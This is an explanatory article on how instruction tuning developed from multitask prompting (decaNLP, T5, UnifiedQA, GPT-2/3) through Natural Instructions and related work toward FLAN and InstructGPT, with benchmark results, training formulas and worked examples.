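# Instruction tuning from multitask prompting to InstructGPT, 2018 to 2022

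## How a language model is told which task to do

Instruction tuning trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary words. Developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a correct response. The aim is for the model to also follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. In *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe the method as a bridge between the model's original training objective of predicting the next word and users' objective of having the model do as they ask.

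Researchers developed instruction tuning between 2018 and early 2022. The best-known results are FLAN, which Google described in September 2021, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. Both began as ordinary language models, so this section starts with how such models work and how people got them to do particular tasks before instruction tuning.

### Pre-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "of" very little. To generate text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer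 text.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest training run. Developers feed the model billions of words from web pages, books and encyclopedias. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word that actually follows more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word.

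A language model learns a good deal during pre-training. Predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes some knowledge of literature. But the resulting model, often called a raw or base model, has been trained only to continue text, so someone still has to connect text continuation to the task at hand.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

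In the late 2010s, researchers usually adapted a pre-trained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for that task, such as questions with their answers. Fine-tuning worked well on benchmarks, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists several drawbacks. Each new task typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also rely on accidental patterns in the data, so that its benchmark score overstates how well it performs the task elsewhere.

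Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, add that storage is a burden because each task requires its own full set of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model the size of FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, takes up 274 gigabytes, so ten tasks would require 2,740 gigabytes.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user writes a text, called the prompt, whose likely continuation is the answer. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is the question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:". Pre-training text contains many lists of questions and answers in this format, so "Charles" is a probable next word, and then "Darwin".

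Brown and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, sorted prompts by the number of worked examples in them. A few-shot prompt contains several examples of the task with their answers, followed by the new case. GPT-3 was usually given between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has no examples, only a description of the task in words.

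More examples generally helped. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several (few-shot). Zero-shot prompts are the most convenient for users but the hardest for the model, and Brown and colleagues concede that they can be hard for people too. For example, a person told to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include.

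A test on a new task is called "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no worked example, even if the model was already fine-tuned on a million examples of other tasks. Most claims made for instruction tuning are about zero-shot performance in this sense.

### When a raw model continues the request

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example of a model failing to follow a bare instruction. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 produced more requests of the same type instead of an explanation. The output OpenAI printed contained four, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

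This is quite a reasonable prediction. A web page that contains such a line could well be a teacher's list of exercises, where the next line is another exercise, and nothing in the prompt rules that out. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a second failure, in which a model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." The model extended the English sentence instead of translating it.

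Users of raw models worked around this by writing the task as the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next, for example by putting "A:" after a question. This careful wording is known as prompt engineering. Bosma and Wei considered it unintuitive for practitioners, and it did not work for every task. GPT-3 still did poorly on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggests that zero-shot prompts are weak because, without examples, they may look too little like anything in the pre-training data.

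In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues begin by observing that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. That fits the moon-landing case, because a better predictor of web pages may produce a more convincing list of exercises.

### One movie review, three routes

Fine-tuning, prompting and instruction tuning are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same task, such as deciding whether the review "best RomCom since Pretty Woman" is positive or negative.

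To fine-tune a model to classify reviews as positive or negative, a developer first collects thousands of reviews, each labelled with a number. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces one that begins "Did not like the service that I was provided" and is labelled 0, for negative. After training, the model receives only the review and returns a label. It needs no instruction because it has only one task. Anyone who wants a translation has to start again with another dataset.

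To use a language model that has not been instruction-tuned, the user has to rephrase the task as an unfinished sentence. For classifying the sentiment of a movie review, Bosma and Wei give the example "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is _". The user then checks whether the model gives "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. A few-shot prompt puts several labeled reviews before this sentence.

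With instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the model once on a mixture of tasks such as translation, summarization and question answering, each introduced by a sentence saying what to do. Afterwards, the user can write "Classify this movie review as positive or negative" and add the review, even if the mixture contained no reviews. In that case, sentiment classification is an unseen task, one that the developers kept out of fine-tuning and use only for testing.

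Wei and colleagues measured all of these on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from movie reviews where guessing would score 50%. LaMDA-PT is the raw Google model they used to make FLAN. T5 is an earlier Google model with 11 billion parameters.

| Route | Model | Reviews with answers supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for this task | T5 | A full training set | 97.5% |
| Prompt a raw model, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT | None | 51.0% |
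| Prompt a raw model, few-shot | LaMDA-PT | 5 | 92.3% |
| Instruction-tune, then prompt zero-shot | FLAN | None | 92.6% |

The comparison between LaMDA-PT and FLAN is more informative because they are the same model before and after tuning. T5 is a different and much smaller model, so the five-point gap between it and FLAN does not isolate the effect of task-specific training.

The jump from 51.0% to 92.6% on SST-2 probably overstates the benefit of instruction tuning somewhat. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT prompts that OpenAI had optimized for GPT-3, without adapting the wording to it. GPT-3 reached 71.6% zero-shot. SST-2 also shows the largest gain of the four sentiment datasets in the paper. On IMDB, another set of movie reviews, LaMDA-PT already scored 76.9% zero-shot, and FLAN scored 94.1%.

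In the few-shot row, five examples in the prompt took the raw model from chance to 92.3% without changing any parameters, so it could already distinguish praise from complaint but needed a clearer indication of the task. Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can improve results, which suggests that examples largely convey the task and the format of the answer. OpenAI similarly described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompts alone.

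### The training objective

Training on pairs of prompt and desired response goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the algorithm minimizes this quantity, the loss, which Princeton NLP's *Large Language Models* (2026) gives in essentially the same form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

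Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens of the correct response before position $i$. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. If the response is the single token "positive", the loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

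A longer response adds a term to the loss for each additional token. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples instructs the model to translate "No tenía lavandería" into English, with the target "It didn't have a laundry facility". The algorithm scores the model on "It" given the instruction and the Spanish sentence, then on each later token given the same prompt and the target tokens before it. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response given the prompt, so lowering the loss makes that response more probable.

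Pre-training minimizes the same sum over every token of a document, with no separate prompt. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and responses that people have prepared. The prompt serves as context, and only the response tokens count towards the loss.

Fine-tuning for one task can also use this formula if the label is written as a word. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but adds a description of the task to $x$ and takes the pairs from dozens of tasks instead of one. The extra training is also short, with FLAN taking less than 2% as many steps as the pre-training of LaMDA-PT.

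Instruction tuning has since become routine. Jurafsky and Martin's August 2026 edition divides the training of modern language models into four stages: pre-training, instruction tuning, preference alignment (training on judgements of which of two responses is better) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Instruction tuning gives the last two stages a model that already responds to requests.

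### What was new, and how long it took

The history of the method raises the questions of what each step added conceptually to earlier work and how much time passed between steps.

The second question matters to people who study the delay between an idea in AI and its use. Some ideas need larger models or faster computers, so hardware trends give a rough guide to when they will arrive. Others only need somebody to try them or write the data. Those could have come sooner, and there may be more of them unused at any given time. Instruction tuning is a good case for telling the two kinds apart because so much of what it needed already existed: a standard loss, pre-trained models, and public datasets that researchers could rephrase as instructions.

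Bosma and Wei wrote that FLAN was "not the first to train on a set of instructions", but that to their knowledge they were the first to do it at scale and to show that it improves a model's ability to generalize. Publication dates can also mislead. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, but customers had been using test versions for more than a year. The company had deployed an early one in January 2021, eight months before the FLAN paper appeared.

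## One text format for every task, 2018 to 2020

Training one model on dozens of tasks requires a common format, which the tasks lacked for a long time. A sentiment classifier returned a number that stood for "positive" or "negative", a question-answering system often returned the start and end positions of the answer in a passage, and a translation system returned a sentence. Researchers who wanted one model to handle several of these tasks usually built a separate output layer for each, and sometimes used a separate loss as well. The choice of output layer determined the task, so the model could not attempt a task that had no layer.

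Writing every input and every answer as ordinary text removes this obstacle. Multitask training then only requires mixing the datasets under one loss, and a user can at least type in a task that the developers never thought of. Five projects between 2018 and mid-2020 used this approach, differing mainly in how they indicated the task to the model.

### From output layers to words

In *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), McCann, Keskar and colleagues wrote ten tasks as questions about a passage. Each example in their collection, decaNLP, has a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is the English sentence and the answer is the German one. For sentiment, *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) gives the question as "Is this review negative or positive?", and the answer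 is one of those two words. Where a dataset marked the answer by its position in the passage, the words at that position became the answer. The other tasks include summarization, natural language inference (NLI), turning questions into database queries and working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used a short prefix instead of a question. Their model, Google's T5, receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to output "Das ist gut." For a dataset that rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, they rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and converted it to text, so 2.57 became "2.6". A model that produces free text could answer a classification question with a word that is not a label, such as "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues decided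 to count such answers as wrong, but never saw one from a trained model.

*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) dropped the prefix as well. It fine-tuned T5 on question answering alone, in four formats: answers copied from a passage, free-form answers, multiple choice, and yes or no. The input contains only the question, followed by any answer options and passage, so the model has to infer the format from the content.

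The remaining two projects did no fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They prompted it with hints, such as adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long, didn't read") after an article to get a summary. GPT-3 extended this approach with the zero-shot and few-shot prompts described in the previous section.

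### One inference item in five formats

Raffel and colleagues illustrate NLI with the premise "I hate pigeons", which entails the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". The table shows this example in each format. The GPT-2 and UnifiedQA papers contain no NLI test, so those two rows are illustrations in the style of their other inputs.

| System | Input | Expected output | What indicates the task |
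|---|---|---|---|
| decaNLP | Question: "Hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" Context: "Premise: I hate pigeons." | entailment | A question that lists the possible answers |
| GPT-2 (illustration) | "I hate pigeons. My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. True or false?" | true | A hint in words |
| T5 | "mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." | entailment | A label, the name of the dataset |
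| UnifiedQA (illustration) | "Does the writer feel animosity towards pigeons?", then "I hate pigeons." | yes | Only the question itself |
| GPT-3 | "I hate pigeons. question: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. true, false, or neither? answer:" | true | A question that lists the possible answers, plus solved items in a few-shot prompt |

T5's input is the only one that an English speaker could not answer without further explanation. Its prefix, "mnli", names a dataset of about 393,000 NLI training examples but does not describe the task. T5 uses a different prefix, "rte", for a second NLI dataset, where the possible answers are "entailment" and "not_entailment". Someone with a third NLI dataset would have no prefix to use, because a new prefix means nothing until the model has trained on it. Some T5 prefixes, such as the one for translation, read like instructions. But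 Raffel and colleagues found that changing a prefix's exact wording had little effect, as one would expect if fine-tuning teaches the model to associate any fixed string with its task.

The same could happen to decaNLP's questions, since each task, such as sentiment classification, always used identical wording. There is some evidence that it did not happen completely. When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment question with "happy" and "angry" after training, accuracy dropped only slightly. Their network had learned to choose its label by copying it from the question, so it was using at least part of the wording, though this test changed only the names of the answers and not the task.

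### Mixing labelled datasets

A shared format made joint training possible, but did not make the tasks help each other much. McCann and colleagues scored each of the ten tasks from 0 to 100. Their best network trained on all ten reached a total of 571.7 out of 1,000. Ten networks of the same design, each trained on one task, totaled 586.1, although using them together would also require a way to choose between them. Joint training cut the translation score almost in half, from 25.5 to 13.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It also lowered the score for writing database queries from 72.6 to 58.7. It helped most with relation extraction, which means finding facts in a text, such as who illustrated a book. That score rose from 15.6 to 34.7 on a test of kinds of relation that were absent from the training data.

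Raffel and colleagues studied how much of each dataset to put in the mixture. If a model draws examples in proportion to dataset size, the largest datasets crowd out the rest. If it draws equally from every dataset, it sees the small ones so often that it memorizes them. Their compromise is to sample in proportion to size, but to treat every dataset above a limit $K$ as if it had only $K$ examples. If dataset $m$ has $e_m$ examples and there are $N$ datasets, the probability that the next training example comes from dataset $m$ is

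$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min(e_n, K)}$$

A mixture of three decaNLP datasets could contain MNLI with 392,702 training examples, a summarization set with 287,227 and a sentiment set with 6,920. Without a limit, their shares would be 57%, 42% and 1%. With $K$ at 65,536, the two large sets count as equal in size and get 47.5% each, while the sentiment set rises to 5%. The limit changes only the odds of drawing from each set, and the model still sees each drawn example in full.

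Equal mixing scored 76.1 on GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks, and the best limit scored 81.7. These mixtures also contained unlabelled text for pre-training. The ordinary procedure of pre-training first and then fine-tuning separately scored 83.3, and no mixing strategy matched it on every benchmark. Multitask training caught up only when Raffel and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on each task.

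One of their experiments resembled the later test of instruction tuning. They trained a model on all but one of the tasks in the mixture, fine-tuned it on the missing task, and then measured its performance on that task. The results were almost as good as the ordinary procedure's on GLUE (82.0 against 83.3) and slightly better on SuperGLUE, a harder successor (71.7 against 71.4). The experiment shows that a multitask model can adapt to a new task when given its training set, but not whether the model could do the task at all before fine-tuning.

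T5's headline results also come from fine-tuning the model on each task and then testing it on new examples of that task. The version with 11 billion parameters set new records on 18 of the 24 tasks, and its SuperGLUE score of 88.9 nearly matched the human score of 89.8.

decaNLP and UnifiedQA went one step further and tested new datasets without any fine-tuning on them. McCann and colleagues' network got 62% on SNLI, another three-way NLI dataset, where guessing would get about a third. Fine-tuning raised this to 87%. On Amazon and Yelp reviews it got 82.1% and 80.8%, having trained on the sentiment of movie reviews. McCann and colleagues argued that questions in natural language would let a model generalize to completely new tasks through related descriptions. When they moved to new tasks, though, such as finding names in a text or translating into Czech, they fine-tuned the network first.

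Khashabi and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on eight datasets and evaluated it on 20. On 12 datasets absent from training, it averaged 60.7, while the best single-format version averaged 45.8. It also worked on a dataset with eight answer options per question, although its multiple-choice training had mostly involved four. The researchers attributed these results to training on closely related tasks, and suspected that earlier multitask work had failed to generalize because it covered too many kinds of task. Instruction tuning later worked with a much broader mixture.

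All 12 new datasets used formats that UnifiedQA had trained on, but the model did much worse on a format it had not seen. When Khashabi and colleagues removed BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset, from the training mixture, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50, so the model was presumably giving some other kind of answer most of the time. Training on three other answer formats did not provide enough variety to teach the 11-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no when the wording called for it, as in the BoolQ question "Was America the first country to have a president?"

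### Tasks already present in web text

Radford and colleagues doubted that researchers could ever assemble enough labelled tasks. The two most ambitious multitask projects they knew of had trained on 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. Models typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize, so if each pair counts as one example, multitask training might need that many pairs. This estimate gave Radford and colleagues a reason to look for tasks elsewhere, though it was probably too pessimistic, since instruction tuning later got useful results from dozens of tasks.

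"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, starts from the observation that a general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. decaNLP had shown that the task, input and output can all be written as text. A translation example can therefore be a single sequence containing the words "translate to french", an English sentence and its French version. A language model trained on such sequences learns to predict every part of them, including the French given everything before it. The translation loss is thus part of the ordinary pre-training loss, and a model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. In practice, training may not get close to that optimum. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

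Real web pages are messier than these sequences, but they contain tasks with their answers. One page that Radford and colleagues found quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that can translate will predict "parfum" better than one that cannot. The researchers speculated that a language model with enough capacity would learn to infer and perform the tasks it encounters in text because doing so improves its predictions. On this hypothesis, zero-shot ability comes from pre-training, which is already an implicit form of multitask training.

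To test it, they trained GPT-2 on about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and then gave it standard tasks with no fine-tuning. The results were mixed:

- On CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, where people score 89. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. But GPT-2 often seemed to use simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.
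- Adding "TL;DR:" raised its summarization score from 15.0 to 21.4, so the hint clearly affected what the model did. Picking three random sentences from the article scored 21.0.
- It reached 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired translations. Still, the training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because Radford and colleagues had tried to filter out other languages.

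These tasks were new in that nobody had fine-tuned the model for them. But under the hypothesis, the pre-training data already included many of them, so it is hard to call them unseen.

GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, scored 81.5 zero-shot on CoQA, which fits the claim that the ability grows with capacity. Performance on NLI improved much less. On RTE, where guessing gets 50%, GPT-3 reached 69.0% with 32 solved examples in the prompt, while fine-tuned T5 reached 92.5%. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at about the chance level of 33%. This could support the hypothesis, since web pages rarely present two statements with a verdict on whether the second follows from the first. Brown and colleagues suggested instead that GPT-3 may be handicapped on tasks that require comparing two passages because it reads text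 in only one direction.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also left open whether a few-shot prompt teaches the model a task or only helps it recognize one from pre-training, and suggested that the answer varies by task. The ability to translate must come largely from pre-training. But the paper introduced a task that web text is unlikely to contain, removing random punctuation and spaces from inside a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8.3% zero-shot and 67.2% few-shot, so it seems to have learned much of this task from the examples in the prompt. Among these five projects, such puzzles came closest to testing a model on new tasks without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 did poorly on them when given only a description.

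The evidence for implicit multitask learning was suggestive but indirect. Larger models did better at more tasks, and hints changed their behaviour, but nobody had removed a task from the web text and retrained the model to see whether the ability disappeared. Even finding every instance of a task in billions of words would be difficult. The developers of T0 later tested the hypothesis differently, by making the multitask training explicit.

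### What was missing in mid-2020

Brown and colleagues credit McCann and colleagues with first formalizing the use of natural-language instructions in a supervised multitask model, at least two years before GPT-3. However, decaNLP had only ten tasks, and its model did not start from a large pre-trained language model. T5 trained a large pre-trained model on a mixture of tasks, but identified many of them by dataset names. UnifiedQA covered only question answering. OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 on any tasks, which Brown and colleagues left for future work. They considered multitask training promising but limited by the labour of collecting datasets by hand, and suggested generating a broader set of explicit tasks.

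None of the five projects fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on many kinds of task, with varied written instructions, and then tested it on kinds of task it had not trained on. Most of the materials for this were available. Raffel and colleagues had released T5's code and parameters, including those of the 11-billion-parameter version, and many labelled datasets were public, but there was not yet a large collection of written instructions to go with them.

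## Natural Instructions and the test on unseen tasks

Until about 2020, most benchmark scores, including T5's, measured how well a model handled new examples of a task it had trained on. Instruction tuning needs a different test, in which the model works from a description of a task it has not trained on. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) called this ability cross-task generalization in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, and built the Natural Instructions dataset to measure it.

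An ordinary supervised model $M$ maps an input to an output, $M(x) = y$. In the cross-task setting, every task $t$ also has an instruction $I_t$, and the model has to produce

$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

The model is trained on the instructions, inputs and outputs of a set of seen tasks, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{seen}}$. It is then tested on a second set, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{unseen}}$, which shares no tasks with the first and contributes no training data.

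Without an instruction, the model can only guess which task to do, because the same input can belong to several. In some Natural Instructions tasks, for example, the input is a passage with a question. Depending on the task, the model has to answer the question, write a plausible wrong answer, or decide whether the answer is a number, a date or a phrase from the passage.

Other researchers had worked on parts of this problem since October 2020.

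### Crowdworker instructions for an untuned model

Researchers already had many detailed task instructions, but had written them for people. Crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk create many datasets by reading a page of guidance and then writing or labeling examples. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) adapted this guidance for GPT-2 and tested the model on the crowdworkers' tasks without fine-tuning.

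In the three main tests, GPT-2 had to write new examples for SNLI (the natural language inference dataset), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and NewsQA (questions about news stories). Human judges checked 500 outputs per dataset. If an output began with a valid answer, they ignored any irrelevant text after it. GPT-2 succeeded on 0.4% of attempts for SNLI, 0.2% for SQuAD and 4.2% for NewsQA.

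It did little better on simpler instructions. When told to list all the nouns in a sentence, it was right 9% of the time. When told to write a particular word of a sentence, such as the fourth, it was right 2% of the time, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always answering "the".

Many of the errors resemble GPT-3's response to the moon-landing request. In 24% of the NewsQA outputs, GPT-2 wrote more news highlights instead of questions about the ones in the prompt. When asked to find a word by its position, it repeated the sentence or the instruction 46% of the time. The NewsQA guidance forbids "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of outputs contained at least one forbidden question.

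These results show that a raw model with 1.5 billion parameters could not follow such instructions, but not whether the obstacle was its size or its training. Efrat and Levy had applied in June 2020 for access to GPT-3 and were still waiting. They suggested that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. They also argued that instructions are strictly more expressive than few-shot prompts, because an instruction can include examples and also state what not to do.

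### Training on task descriptions

A month later, *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) trained models on task descriptions. In its dataset, ZEST, each task is a question that someone could ask about many documents, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Each question comes with about 20 passages. Crowdworkers wrote the questions about US presidents, dog breeds and national parks. ZEST has 538 tasks for training and 599 different ones for testing.

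Weller and colleagues wanted to know how many tasks a model could do reliably, which an average over all examples does not show. They therefore scored each task separately and counted the share of tasks on which the model reached a threshold $T$:

$$C@T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\mu_j \geq T)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $\mu_j$ is the model's score on task $j$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that scores 60% on every task gets 0 at a threshold of 90%.

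The 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 56 on the test examples, but reached 90% on only 12% of the tasks. The human estimate was 42%, although it rests on one researcher's answers to 55 tasks. T5 had particular trouble with small changes of wording. When crowdworkers altered a question, for example by replacing "waterfall" with "canyon", T5 reached 90% on both versions in only 5% of cases.

Weller and colleagues also trained T5 without the questions. Its average score on the development tasks fell from 56 to 1, because it answered "not applicable" every time. T5 needed the questions, but any system would have, since it can't tell from a passage about a national park which of many possible questions to answer.

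*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (January 2021) also used ZEST and defined the problem formally. A task is a pair $(d, \mathcal{D})$ of a description and a set of examples. The model trains on both, and at test time it receives a new description and an input, with no further training. Mishra and colleagues used essentially the same set-up three months later.

In the paper's illustration, a training task is "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" and the new task is "Are there fish in this national park that live in caves?" Most people would probably call these the same kind of question, and UnifiedQA's scheme would put both in its yes/no format. Generalizing from one to the other is a weaker result than generalizing from answering questions to writing them.

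### How different an unseen task has to be

Two papers from April 2021 used a much wider range of tasks, and the researchers behind both had to decide when a task counts as new. Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, observe that there is no agreed definition. Almost every dataset could count as a separate task, since each has its own labels and kind of text, or they could all count as the same task, since they all fit a question-answering format.

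In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) collected 160 datasets in a text-to-text format and divided them into seen and unseen tasks in eight ways. They trained BART-Base, a pre-trained model with 139 million parameters, on the seen tasks. They then fine-tuned it on each unseen task, using 16 labelled examples per class for classification tasks and 32 examples in total for other tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original BART-Base on the same examples.

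Their measure is the average relative gain. If the first stage raises one task's score from 50 to 70 (a gain of 40%) and lowers another's from 40 to 30 (a loss of 25%), the average is 7.5%. With 120 training tasks and 20 test tasks chosen at random, the average gain was 35%. When they trained on 57 other classification tasks and tested on eight natural language inference datasets, it was 17%.

On a fixed set of ten classification tasks, training on 45 other classification tasks improved performance by 11.7%, and training on 45 tasks of other kinds improved it by 11.9%. Ye and colleagues concluded that their categories, which followed the usual grouping by format and goal, might not match the skills that transfer between tasks.

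*CrossFit* extends Raffel and colleagues' experiment, which left one task out of T5's training mixture, by using far fewer examples of the missing task. It shows that multitask training makes a new task easier to learn. But the model still learned each unseen task by fine-tuning on labelled examples, so the experiment did not test whether it could follow a description of the task.

Zhong and colleagues did test this, but only for classification. They wrote 441 yes/no questions, such as "Does the tweet express anger?", for 204 labels in 43 datasets. They then fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on these questions, a step they called meta-tuning, and tested it on unseen datasets without giving it any examples.

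To decide which tasks were unseen, Natural Instructions tagged each dataset with properties such as "emotion" or "social media". Two datasets with the same tags counted as similar, and a model tested on one could not train on the other. For example, a model tested on movie reviews could not train on hotel reviews. FLAN later applied a similar rule to whole clusters of datasets.

They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that the model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen correct case than to an incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The main results were:

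- Meta-tuning beat a UnifiedQA model of the same size by 3.3 points on average. It was better by more than a point on 59.5% of the questions and worse by more than a point on 28.1%.
- Increasing the model from 220 million to 770 million parameters added 6.3 points.
- A model that began with random parameters instead of pre-trained ones scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.
- Allowing similar datasets into training added only 0.7 points, although Zhong and colleagues suspected that their collection had too few similar datasets for this to help much.

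They concluded that the model gains most of its ability from pre-training and that meta-tuning teaches it to use what it already knows. The model without pre-training failed, which supports the first conclusion. They also found that training 20 times longer reduced performance on unseen tasks by about 3 points. This may be because the model began to memorize which question went with which dataset, much as T5 may have learned to treat "mnli" as a fixed code.

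### Turning crowdsourcing pages into instructions

Mishra and colleagues returned to the guidance written for crowdworkers, but used it as training data. They obtained the original guidance and the workers' raw answers from the creators of existing datasets, most of which were for question answering. Nine datasets supplied nearly all the tasks.

The guidance often covers many steps. Workers on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, first write a question about a passage and then answer it. MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, has 19 steps. Mishra and colleagues made each step a separate task with its own instructions, inputs and outputs. They then corrected the text, cut repetitions, added missing examples and explanations, and sorted everything into the same fields. This took several hours per task.

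The table shows a shortened version of one MC-TACO instruction, followed by an input from the dataset.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Writing questions that need common sense about how long events last |
| Definition | Write a question about the duration of an event in the sentence. Brushing teeth, for instance, usually takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | The question need not have a single correct answer. |
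| Things to avoid | Questions that the sentence answers explicitly |
| Positive example | Sentence: "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired." Question: "How long did Jack play basketball?" Reason: it asks about the duration of an event. |
| Negative example | Sentence: "He spent two hours on his homework." Question: "How long did he do his homework?" Reason: the sentence gives the answer. |
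| Prompt | Ask a question on "event duration" based on the provided sentence. |
| New input | A sentence about Preetam, who vows to marry Nandini should they meet again |
| Reference answer | "How long had they known each other?" |

The finished dataset has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Mishra and colleagues took at most 6,500 examples from each task so that the largest tasks would not dominate. The limit $K$ in T5's mixture has the same purpose. To check whether people could follow the instructions, they gave them 240 examples from 12 tasks, and more than 96% of the answers were correct.

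These instructions are much more detailed than decaNLP's questions or T5's prefixes. On average, each has a 65.5-token definition, 4.9 positive examples and 2.2 negative examples. The full format is therefore closer to a few-shot prompt than to a zero-shot one, and a gain from "instructions" could come from the definition, the examples or both.

### The effect of instructions on BART

For the main experiment, Mishra and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as question generation and classification, and randomly chose two from each for testing, which left 49 for training. They fine-tuned BART-base on the training tasks in two ways, once with the full instruction before every input and once with the input alone.

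Mishra and colleagues scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an output shares with a reference answer in the same order. In the MC-TACO example, the output "How long did they know each other?" would share five of its seven words with the reference and score 71 out of 100. "How long would their wedding last?" also follows the instruction but would score only 31. They excluded tasks from the test set if automatic scoring seemed too unreliable. Even so, a score of 32 does not mean the model got 32% of the answers right.

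BART scored 13 on the unseen tasks without instructions and 32 with them, a gain of 19 percentage points that the paper reports as 19%. The estimated upper bound was 66, from BART models fine-tuned on each test task. Instructions therefore closed about a third of the gap between the score without instructions and the upper bound.

Mishra and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. BART's score on unseen tasks rose consistently with more tasks when it was given instructions, but showed no sign of improvement without them. This was probably their most useful finding for later work, because it gave researchers a reason to collect more tasks and write instructions for them. The same line of work later produced a much larger collection, Super-NaturalInstructions.

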